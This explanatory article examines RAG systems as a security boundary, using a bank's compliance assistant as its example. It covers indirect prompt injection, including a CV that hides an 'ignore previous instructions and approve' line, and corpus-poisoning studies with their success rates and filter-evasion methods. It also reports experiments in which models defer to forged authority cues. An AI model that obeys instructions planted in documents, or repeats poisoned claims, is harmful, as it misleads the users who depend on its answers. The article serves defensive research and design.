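# Trusting what a retrieval system reads: regulatory documents, news feeds and uploaded files as a security boundary

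## How a retrieval system works and where trust enters it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents it never saw in training. A program searches a document store for passages related to the user's question and gives the best matches to the model along with the question. Researchers at Facebook AI Research introduced the method in 2020. Organisations use it because a model's training data goes out of date and omits private or specialised information, and a model that lacks the relevant facts often produces plausible but wrong ones. Adding a document to a store also costs far less than retraining a model, and users can trace an answer to the passage behind it.

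Anyone whose text ends up in the store can influence the system's answers. An attacker who can get a suitable document into the store does not need to alter the model or the user's question.

Suppose a bank's compliance staff use an assistant of this kind. It draws on a regulator's website, a licensed news feed, and files that staff upload, such as clients' letters and consultants' memos. The regulator requires the bank to file a certain report within 30 days, but someone has planted a document in the store that gives the limit as 90 days. An officer asks the assistant how long the bank has to file and gets the answer "90 days", so the bank files two months late.

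### From document to answer

Retrieval starts with intake, where the system fetches or receives a document, checks it, parses it, and admits or refuses it. A crawler downloads the regulator's new pages, the news agency's server delivers articles, and employees drop files into a folder. A parser turns each item into plain text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page because the parser also extracts white text on a white background.

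Most documents are too long to give to a model whole, so the system splits them into chunks, which it stores and retrieves separately. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chunk that is too large buries its central point, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning. Chunking also affects trust, because the sentence with the 30-day deadline may land in a different chunk from the letterhead, the date and the name of the rule. The chunk with the deadline then identifies its source only if the system copied that information into the chunk's metadata.

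An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The chunks, their embeddings and their metadata make up the index, which the system searches.

When the officer asks a question, the system embeds the question too and looks for the nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

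$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

where $q$ is the embedding of the question and $d$ that of a chunk. The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system makes a first selection this way, a second model called a reranker compares those candidates with the question more finely, and the best *k* survive, where *k* is a number that the developer picks. Many current systems combine this with ordinary keyword search.

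The arithmetic that matches passages to a question doesn't measure whether they are true. "File within 30 days" and "file within 90 days" differ by one number, and both match the officer's question very closely.

Last, a program assembles the prompt from the developer's instructions, the chosen chunks and the question. The model writes its answer from that text and from what it learned in training. According to Mu and colleagues, the planted document succeeds only if it ranks among the top *k* chunks and then leads the model to the attacker's answer despite whatever else the model has read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence but ends with a stage for response and remediation, which covers delivery of the answer and the repair work after a bad one.

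### Trust boundaries and security boundaries

A trust boundary is a point, guarded or not, where data passes from a less trusted party into a more trusted part of a system. The bank's assistant has one at each of its three intakes, a fourth where it combines text from outsiders with the developer's instructions to form the prompt, and a fifth where its answer reaches an officer who may act on it.

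A security boundary is a point where the system enforces a stated policy on all data that passes, whatever it contains. Suppose the bank forbids uploaded files from entering the index under the regulator's name. If code sets each file's source field according to the channel the file came through, the policy holds even for an upload that opens with "Official notice from the regulator". If the policy is only a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be careful with uploads, how the model treats that file depends on the wording of both the prompt and the file.

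*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, explains why the model cannot do this job alone. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, a web form's name field, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Current models, David C writes, "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt".

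David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a document in the hope that a model reading it will follow them. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which an outsider tricks a program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

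Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to rank its developer's instructions above anything in a document, or by marking the retrieved text as data. David C considers these measures useful but denies that they amount to enforcement. By the definition above, a security boundary applies its policy whatever the data contains, but a model's trained resistance depends on the wording, which an attacker can keep changing. A model that ignores nearly every hidden instruction may be good enough for summarising press cuttings, but not for a system that can send money. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He advises putting deterministic safeguards outside the model and limiting what the system can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison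 and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

Even a perfect cure for prompt injection would not stop the planted deadline, because "File within 90 days" contains no instruction to the assistant. A model that kept instructions and data strictly apart would still repeat the 90, just as a database behind parameterised queries will store a wrong date. Whether the regulator issued a passage depends on the passage's history, which can't be established from the words alone. Somebody has to check that history where it is available, which is mostly at intake, and record the result. Xu and colleagues similarly say that detecting injected instructions or training the model better can reduce harm once text has reached the model, but that neither prevents corpus poisoning, in which an attacker places or alters documents so that the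 system later gives the answers the attacker wants.

### Who can write, who can read, and what they want

Write access here means any route by which a person's words reach the store, with or without a login. The regulator's web team has it, and so does anyone who breaks into the regulator's site or gets the crawler to accept a lookalike site. The news agency's journalists and the companies whose press releases it carries have it too. So do bank employees, and clients whose letters those employees upload without reading in full.

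Anyone who can question the assistant has read access. By asking many well-chosen questions, they may work out whether a particular document is in the store, or recover its text piece by piece. Someone who obtains the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct the passages they were made from. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* warned that when several groups share one index, a search for one group can return another group's chunks unless the system checks permissions.

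Xu and colleagues sort attackers' aims by three standard security properties: integrity, availability and confidentiality. Integrity covers two different aims in a retrieval system, so the table lists them separately.

| What the attacker wants | What happens at the bank | Access that can suffice | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false answer | The assistant gives 90 days for a 30-day deadline | Write | Integrity |
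| An obeyed instruction | A hidden line in a client's letter makes the assistant leave that client out of a risk summary | Write | Integrity |
| A refusal | A planted passage makes the assistant decline all questions about filing | Write | Availability |
| A leak | A trainee's questions draw out a confidential investigation memo | Read | Confidentiality |

The rows overlap in practice, since a hidden instruction can itself order a false answer, a refusal or a disclosure.

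Attackers also differ in how many answers they want to change. Whoever wrote the 90-day document was targeting one known question. A lender that wants the assistant to describe it favourably in every future answer is targeting many questions that it can't know in advance, and the bank could test dozens of them individually without noticing the bias. Xu and colleagues count the papers on each kind of target separately. The broad kind accounts for 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey but only 2 of the 56 defence papers.

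### What researchers have worked on

Xu and colleagues survey 135 studies that first became public between May 2020 and April 2026, with 64 on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. They assign each attack and defence to the first point in the pipeline where it acts.

| First point of action | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval (documents and the store) | 42 | 4 |
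| During retrieval (query, search, ranking) | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval (prompt and generation) | 1 | 21 |
| Private content (extraction; access control and privacy) | 16 | 19 |

About two thirds of the attack papers begin before retrieval, compared with one in fourteen defence papers. Two of those four defence papers, *D-RAG* and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal with provenance, the record of where a document came from and what has happened to it since. The other two, *RAG-Forensics* and *Who Taught the Lie?*, trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it, which helps only after the system has given the bad answer.

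The labelling rule produces part of this gap. A paper on planting a document that contains a hidden command counts as "before retrieval", because planting comes first, even if the command takes effect in the prompt. That is largely why the third row shows a single attack. A defence against the same threat that filters planted passages out of the search results counts as "during retrieval". The 33 defence papers in the two middle rows include many attempts to stop planted documents, so comparing 42 attacks with 4 defences understates the work on defence. Most defences against corpus poisoning act once the document is already in the store.

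That timing is a disadvantage because many of the later defences either check for something odd about a passage, such as unnatural wording, or assume that genuine passages outnumber planted ones. The first kind has little to detect in a fluent paragraph about filing deadlines that differs from the true one by a single number. Xu and colleagues report that attack papers increasingly use such fluent, well-fitting text.

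The counts also depend on how the papers were selected. A language model screened the 17,256 records from the search, and 552 works qualified. Experts then chose 132 of those and added three more, so the table omits more than three quarters of the eligible literature. A gap as wide as 42 to 4 would probably remain even if that choice was considerably biased, but the exact ratio deserves no weight, and Xu and colleagues call their work a "qualitative synthesis".

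The search terms are a bigger limitation. Every record had to mention both RAG and security in its title or abstract. Digital signatures, authenticated feeds and malware scanners are obvious tools for protecting an intake, but they are older than RAG, and papers about them would seldom pass that filter. The 4 therefore measures how little RAG researchers have written about intake, and the protection a bank could buy or build today may be much better than a reader would infer from that number. Counts of papers also don't show how often anyone attacks a real system or how well any defence works.

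### Where the subject falls in the OWASP ranking

Many security teams work from a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free guidance. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The order, as SC Media reported in an article produced with the project, is:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
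3. Excessive agency (too many permissions or too much autonomy)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

No single entry on the list covers a retrieval system that reads hostile documents. The hidden line in the client's letter belongs under the first entry. The 90-day document fits the fifth, which now covers data poisoned at the retrieval stage, according to the software company Respan (2026). The officer's misplaced confidence in the answer fits the seventh. The ninth is the entry written for retrieval. Respan treats the embedding layer as part of the trust boundary wherever similarity search determines what the model receives, and notes that many attacks there succeed without any instructions in the text. The entry dropped from eighth place in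 the previous edition, so a team working down the list from the top would reach it late.

The ranks rest mostly on opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight, and a record of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, carries the rest. Prompt injection would drop out of the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, and OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting it so hard that few clean exploits become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection or victims seldom noticed it, and the incident data cannot separate these explanations. Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top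 in the incident record.

Planted documents are probably even harder to count. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. A vulnerability database lists software flaws, and a false deadline in one bank's index is not one. If the bank noticed anything wrong, it would most likely record only a late filing.

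## How a planted document reaches an answer

Incident records contain little about planted documents, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers typically take a public set of questions and a store of passages that answer them, add passages supporting wrong answers they have chosen, and count how often the system gives those answers. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

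### Two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the two hurdles for a planted passage the retrieval condition (reaching the top *k*) and the generation condition (swaying the model). For a single planted passage, the chance of a false answer is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}),$$

where the bar means "given that".

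Suppose the bank's assistant retrieves five passages per question, and the 90-day document is among them for 90 of every 100 ways an officer might phrase the question about filing. Zou and colleagues tested general-knowledge questions with one planted passage among five, and the model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time. If that rate held at the bank, the officer would read "90 days" in 0.90 × 0.48 = 43% of cases, and halving either rate would halve that share.

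A planted passage rarely works unless it is both retrieved and able to steer the model. When the researchers planted copies of the question itself, the copies filled all five retrieved places but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 3% of the time, because a question doesn't state an answer. Text tuned only to steer the model never reached the top five and succeeded 2% of the time.

Several planted passages do better than one, since they agree with each other and push genuine text out of the prompt. The success rate rose from 48% with one planted passage among the five to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. The formula then becomes a sum over the number *m* of planted passages that get in:

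$$P(\text{false answer}) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} P(m)\, f(m),$$

where $P(m)$ is the probability that exactly *m* get in and $f(m)$ is the success rate for that number. If someone plants five versions of the 90-day document, and half of the officer's phrasings bring up four of them and the other half all five, the chance of a false answer is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 95%. With all five places taken, the prompt contains no genuine passage about the deadline, and the model has only its training to set against the planted text.

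### PoisonedRAG and the size of the store

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the exact question and can add five passages for it. This attacker cannot read the store or query the model and, in the harder of two variants, knows nothing about the embedding model. The researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and had a language model write passages supporting a wrong answer to each. They also put the question's wording in the passages to make them rank highly.

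In a store of 2,681,468 passages, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 97% of the questions with Google's PaLM 2, and for 88% to 97% with seven other models. The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any response that contained the wrong answer, even in a sentence about an "alternate universe" followed by the truth. Checking GPT-4's responses by hand lowered the attack's success rate on that model from 97% to 92%.

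The researchers put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system. It retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and these changed none of the answers. A bank that tested its assistant on a general set of questions would probably not notice such an attack.

Five planted passages can reach an answer even when the store holds millions of others. When Zou and colleagues put the same questions to a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, about eight times as large, the attack still succeeded for 95% of the questions. The retriever returns only the *k* passages closest to the question, so unrelated passages do not displace the planted ones. Adding twenty million passages about football and botany to the bank's store would not lower the 90-day document's rank.

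*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 225 combinations of document collection, retriever, question and planted information in medical question answering. The planted documents carried many kinds of content, including personal data, and the systems retrieved them accurately for the questions the attacker had chosen. The study found that adding such content moves a document's embedding away from the question's, but the two remain very similar. An attacker can therefore put almost any payload into a document without losing its rank. The study did not measure what a model does with the payload after retrieval.

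### More correct passages, fewer false answers

How well a planted document works depends heavily on how much correct text about the question is in the store, and little on how much text the store holds overall. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on two enlarged versions of each, to which they had added more passages with the right answers. The table shows the results for the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

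| Store | Planted share of the five retrieved passages | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 27% |
| With more correct passages | 48% | 11% | 65% |
| With many more correct passages | 19% | 3% | 89% |

The success rate in the top row is already well below the 97% reported in the original study. Zhang, Xin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to using a different model, since Google has withdrawn PaLM 2. They also used their own set of 100 questions. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, the same attack succeeded between 54% and 76% of the time. Those rates are still serious, but the 97% figure does not apply to retrieval systems in general.

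Both factors fall as the store gains correct text. Genuine passages take places from planted ones, and the planted ones that remain sway the model less. In the middle row, planted passages hold nearly half of the places but succeed only 11% of the time, whereas Zou's team measured 76% with two planted passages out of five. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough. The rates probably differ because most questions in the original store bring up only one correct passage, so planted text competes mainly with passages that are on the subject but don't contain the answer.

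A deadline repeated in the rule, the regulator's guidance and an FAQ page is therefore much safer than one that appears in a single footnote. A bank that removes near-duplicates to save space loses some of this protection. Superseded versions of a rule would also weaken it, because they also support a wrong answer.

Some attacks held up better than PoisonedRAG as the document store grew. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack designed for someone who can add only one passage per question and so must make it as persuasive as possible. In the benchmark, one variant succeeded 88% of the time on the original store, 50% on the enlarged one and 20% on the largest.

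The benchmark also suggests that protection against hidden instructions carries over poorly to false facts. Against planted instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than most of the other models, giving the attacker's answer 65% of the time compared with 94% for GPT-4o-mini. Against PoisonedRAG's false facts, the two models were much closer, at 56% and 61%. Similarly, InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the model reasons over the passages, cut the success rate of one attack that forces refusals from 87% to zero but lowered PoisonedRAG's only from 62% to 57%. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a document, but it has no comparable basis for rejecting a plausible false date.

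### One question or a whole topic

The lender that wants favourable descriptions can't write a passage for each question. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker in this position. They took more than 80 controversial topics from the debate website ProCon.org and had a language model write 40 questions on each. For each topic, the attack reworded five existing documents that already argued for the favoured side, to make them rank highly for many of the questions.

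Another model scored each answer as 0 for opposed, 1 for neutral or 2 for supportive. Answers shifted by an average of 0.49 points after the attack and 0.24 points without it, because answers on such topics vary from one run to the next. The net effect was about 0.25 points, or an eighth of the scale. PoisonedRAG, adapted to the same task, produced a net shift of about 0.1. These shifts count movement in either direction, so they aren't enough to prove that the answers moved the way the attacker wanted.

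A small experiment gives some evidence that poisoned answers can shift readers' views. Fifty-four students used either a clean or a poisoned system for three rounds on each of two topics, then rated their own views from 0 to 1. On whether people should become vegetarian, where the planted material was in favour, the poisoned group averaged 0.61 and the clean group 0.45. On colonising space, where it was against, the poisoned group averaged 0.59 and the clean group 0.76. Both gaps are in the direction of the attack, but with only 27 people in each group and ratings given only afterwards, part of each gap may reflect differences that already existed between the groups.

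An attack on a topic has a weaker effect on each answer than an attack on a single question, but it is much harder to catch. None of the five documents has to contain a false statement, so fact-checking them may turn up nothing. Xu and colleagues argue that defending against such attacks requires examining answers to many questions together. At the bank, that would mean comparing what the assistant writes about one lender with what it writes about similar lenders, and checking whether it keeps drawing on the same few documents.

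### Answers that commit to nothing

An attacker may prefer a useless answer to a false one. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted a single document per question that cast doubt on the answer, for instance by inventing conflicts between sources. The system then discussed the subject fluently without committing to anything, which the researchers call a soft failure. At the bank, the officer might read that filing periods vary with the type of report, that sources differ and that the bank should consider its circumstances.

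The tests used 100 questions from each of three sets, all of which the clean system could answer properly. A language model then judged how useful the answers were after the attack. Between 80% and 98% were soft failures, depending on the model and the question set. Retrieving more passages did not lower the rate, which rose with Mistral-7B from 86% with four passages to 92% with ten. The main experiments used Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

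One planted document is probably enough here because it only has to appear to contradict the other sources, and developers train models to be cautious when sources disagree. Users will also tend to blame a vague answer on gaps in the collection, so nobody looks for a planted document. The harm at the bank would normally be smaller than a late filing, since an officer who gets no deadline from the assistant will look it up. That might still satisfy an attacker who wants staff to stop relying on a particular source.

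### Why filters for odd text miss fluent poison

The most common filter measures perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_{<n})\right).$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and $p(x_n \mid x_{<n})$ is the probability the model gives each token, given the ones before it. The score is low for predictable prose and very high for random characters. A filter rejects passages that score above some threshold.

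A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model scores as unpredictable, works against attacks that leave strings of gibberish in a document. It works badly against text written by a language model, because other models score that text as predictable. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a perplexity filter lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60%.

The soft-failure documents evaded this kind of filter even better. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect filter would score 1 and random guessing 0.5. The AUC was 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, 0.548 on Natural Questions, and 0.197 on a set of financial questions. On the financial set, the planted document therefore had the lower perplexity about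 four times out of five, and a filter that rejected high-perplexity passages would mostly throw out genuine ones. Such a filter may well reject genuine regulatory prose too, because of its nested clauses and cross-references, though these experiments did not include any.

Even a decent filter can flag far more genuine chunks than planted ones. If it wrongly rejects 2% of a million genuine chunks in the store, staff have to review 20,000 false alarms to find perhaps five planted passages.

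Other filters look for traces that a particular attack leaves. PoisonedRAG's passages contain the question almost word for word, which genuine documents rarely do. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simple filter that rejects passages matching the question too closely. It cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and two other older attacks to below 12%. A version that used a language model to spot paraphrases of the question held reworded variants of these attacks to between 6% and 8%. Such a check would take few resources to add to any retrieval system.

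The same researchers then designed CamoDocs, an attack without that trace. It mixes false claims with accurate material on the same subject and alters some words so that the planted documents' embeddings don't cluster tightly. On HotpotQA it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. The question-matching filter barely affected it, with success rates of 75.5% and 72.2%.

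CamoDocs did best on HotpotQA, however. On Natural Questions and the web-search set MS MARCO, with three open models, it averaged 25% to 35% across the same defences, while plain PoisonedRAG averaged 42% to 46%. Evading one kind of filter made its documents less likely to rank highly. The altered words also make parts of the text so absurd that anyone who read a document before admitting it would reject it. One sample describes a musician with an "outstanding instrumental role on Snapchat County scene".

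The strongest defence in these tests was TrustRAG, which removes groups of suspiciously similar passages and passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. It held CamoDocs to 23.9% on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Jung and colleagues also tested TrustRAG with no attack under way. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events that no model can answer from training, it discarded 91% of the retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% that the model reached without any documents. On HotpotQA, where the model can often answer from training, accuracy fell only from 49.1% to 43.7%. The bank's situation would be closer to NeoQA whenever a rule changes, because the new deadline conflicts with the one the model learned. TrustRAG could then discard the new rule, even though supplying such updates is the main reason for retrieving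 documents.

An attacker may not need these tricks. Zou and colleagues also planted their false passages without the added question wording, and these succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, 57% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. A document about the filing deadline that gives the wrong date will often rank well because it is relevant.

### How realistic the experiments are

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know the question, and its exact wording matters somewhat. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions before searching, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Attacks in the benchmark were also weaker in conversations of several turns, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns. But a compliance officer's questions are easy to guess, because every bank subject to the rule will ask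 how long it has to file, and there are a limited number of ways to phrase that question.

In the experiments, systems also retrieve text and rely on it almost automatically. Nearly all the experiments search the store for every question, and the PoisonedRAG tests used a prompt instructing the model to answer from the passages it received. According to Zhang, Xin and colleagues, systems that search only when the model seems to need help resist poisoning well, because they often skip the planted text. This helps the bank little, because it bought the assistant to get answers from current rules and wants a search for every question about deadlines.

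Standard test stores hold millions of passages but often only one good answer per question, which favours the attacker. This makes them a poor model of a news feed, where dozens of independent reports may cover the same event, but quite a fair model of an obscure reporting rule, since a regulator may state a deadline only once.

The largest assumption is write access, since every experiment begins with the planted text already in the store. Zou's team point to earlier research which estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, so the assumption is reasonable for stores built from open websites. Both 2026 studies concede that it is weaker elsewhere: Jung and colleagues mention strict controls on what enters a store and manual curation, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues add checks on provenance. The published success rates therefore leave out a factor, which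 a defender should put back:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{admitted}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{admitted}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

If the bank's intake admits 2% of planted documents, the 43% from the earlier example drops to less than 1%. That figure is for one attempt, and an attacker can try again. With 50 attempts and an independent 2% chance each time, the probability that at least one document gets in is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Rewording a forgery gives the attacker another chance against a filter that scores wording, because each draft may score differently. It doesn't help against a check that the document came from the regulator, because the forgery's origin stays the same.

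## Why models defer to official-looking text

A forger can write anything in a document, including a false account of its origin, but cannot change where it came from. The planted 90-day notice might carry the regulator's letterhead, a reference number and the words "verified official notice". Such wording or formatting is an authority cue, because it suggests an authoritative origin whether or not the document has one. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much these cues change a model's answers, and most found large effects, even where the model initially had the right answer.

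### A note that claims verification

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. Each model saw every question once without a note and once with a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong answer. The note named no source and gave no evidence. Kumar and Chopra counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the note and wrongly with it. For example, Qwen3.5 answered that the moon Ophelia orbits Uranus, but switched to Saturn when the note endorsed Saturn.

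Seven of the eight models flipped on between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly, with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 at the low end and Grok-4.20 at the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only 0.6%. The scoring program could parse only 77% of Gemini's answers, but that share was the same with and without the note. Kumar and Chopra treat the result as genuine because the same wording caused every other model to flip.

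Gemini's resistance to a bare note may not extend to smaller Gemini models or to more natural text. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote web search results to support a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite repeated the wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with an average of 68% across 14 models. Four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated it about half the time.

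Any sentence naming a wrong answer might lead a model to change some of its answers, so Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording on the five models with downloadable weights. A hedged note ("One source suggests") always had the least effect, and a note citing a verified source always had the most. Gemma-4 answered 10% of the questions wrong without a note, about 13% with the hedged note, and 21% when the note said the answer was "strongly suggested". Citing a verified source raised this to 66% to 67%, so most of the effect came from the claim of authority.

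The same claim misled models less often when it appeared in a block marked as a retrieved document. Four models answered 41% to 70% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 83% to 98% for the inserted note. These prompts contained no genuine passage that contradicted the false one, so the rates would probably be lower at the bank whenever the search also returned the real rule.

### Following a source and agreeing with a user

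Developers already train models to avoid sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Deference to sources might be the same fault, in which case the same training would reduce both. Kumar and Chopra tested this by having a user who claimed to be "a domain expert", rather than a source, endorse the wrong answer. With GPT-5.4, the verified source raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the expert user lowered it by 3.1. With Grok-4.20, the source added 79.6 points and the user 0.8. The two effects were much closer in size for Qwen3.5 and the two OLMo models.

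Similar behaviour could still have different causes inside a model, so the researchers looked there too. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The average difference between activations with and without the source's note gives a direction, $\hat{v}$, associated with following the source. The same calculation for the user's claim gives a second direction. The researchers then removed one direction at a time from the activations $h$:

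$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

The table gives the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often three models followed the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

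In all three models, removing the user direction did little or nothing to reduce deference to the source. But the separation is incomplete, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. The researchers could not separate the effects in OLMo-2, and their method had almost no influence on Gemma-4.

A model may still accept and repeat the claims in a forged notice even if it has learned to contradict its users or to ignore commands in documents.

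Removing a general authority direction cut Qwen3.5's rate of following wrong sources from 43% to 5%, but GPT-OSS's only from 60% to 44%. Nobody tested whether the altered models still used correct sources. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a bank using a commercial service doesn't have.

### Which source wins, and how repetition reverses the order

A retrieval system often returns passages that disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The two tables in each pair described the same person, building or event but differed in one value, such as a date of birth. The subjects were invented, so the models could not have learned the right value in training, and neither version was more plausible. The researchers attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers,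 named individuals or social media users, and asked the models which value was right.

They measured a source's influence by the change in the probability that the model gave to an answer:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources}).$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% once A's table has a government label, the label's influence is 20 percentage points. Each pair of tables appeared in both orders, so a tendency to choose the first table could not produce the result.

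Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All the models gave more weight to a table with any named source than to one marked as having none. Most still chose one source's answer when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Schuster and colleagues think that models learn this ranking from human judgements of credibility in their training text.

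Repeating a social media user's table was enough to overturn the models' preference for the government's value. All 13 models favoured the user's value when the prompt contained the user's table twice and the government's once. The extra copy shifted their preference by 30 points on average, and attributing the two copies to different users shifted it by 34. When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's value. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

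This could happen at the bank without an attacker. If the system cuts documents into overlapping chunks, one client's memo can put the same wrong deadline into the prompt twice, while the regulator's text appears only once. Removing all duplicates would fix that but would also discard independent confirmation, which made planted passages much less effective in the poisoning benchmark. Schuster and colleagues also warn against removing duplicates without considering their sources. The system needs a way to check whether two passages have independent origins. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests research agents on this separately from whether their sources support the answer.

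Repetition had less effect on research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed false documents among the search results of two open-source agents, each running on three models. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 55% of reports with one false document and 58% with five. Repetition had a larger effect on Gemini Deep Research, where the rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

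Schuster and colleagues tried warning the models that repetition should not influence their choice. This weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original order. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on 1,500 pairs. An unchanged copy of the model, the teacher $f_t$, answered each question from a prompt without repetition, $C_U$. The copy in training, the student $f_s$, learned to match the teacher's probabilities on that prompt and on a version with one table repeated, $C_R$:

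$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U) \,\|\, f_s(C_U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{KL}\big(f_t(C_U) \,\|\, f_s(C_R)\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 put most of the weight on ignoring the repetition. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government table conflicted with one without a source, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for government sources. It also worked on kinds of source that were not in the training pairs.

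The method has been shown to work only on short, tidy tables and one small model. It also preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, so a table falsely labelled as a government agency's would still benefit from the label.

### When deference is right

Models should give a real regulator more weight than an anonymous post. In *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), a model scored websites' authority from their addresses alone and kept only the highest-scoring pages. On 120 yes/no questions about current affairs, medicine and similar subjects, this raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 58.3% to as much as 76.7%, while selecting pages by relevance lowered it.

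To measure both the benefit and the harm of deference, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each with a line stating which answer a certain person favoured. In medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. Higher-ranked people generally influenced the models more, whether the answer they endorsed was right or wrong.

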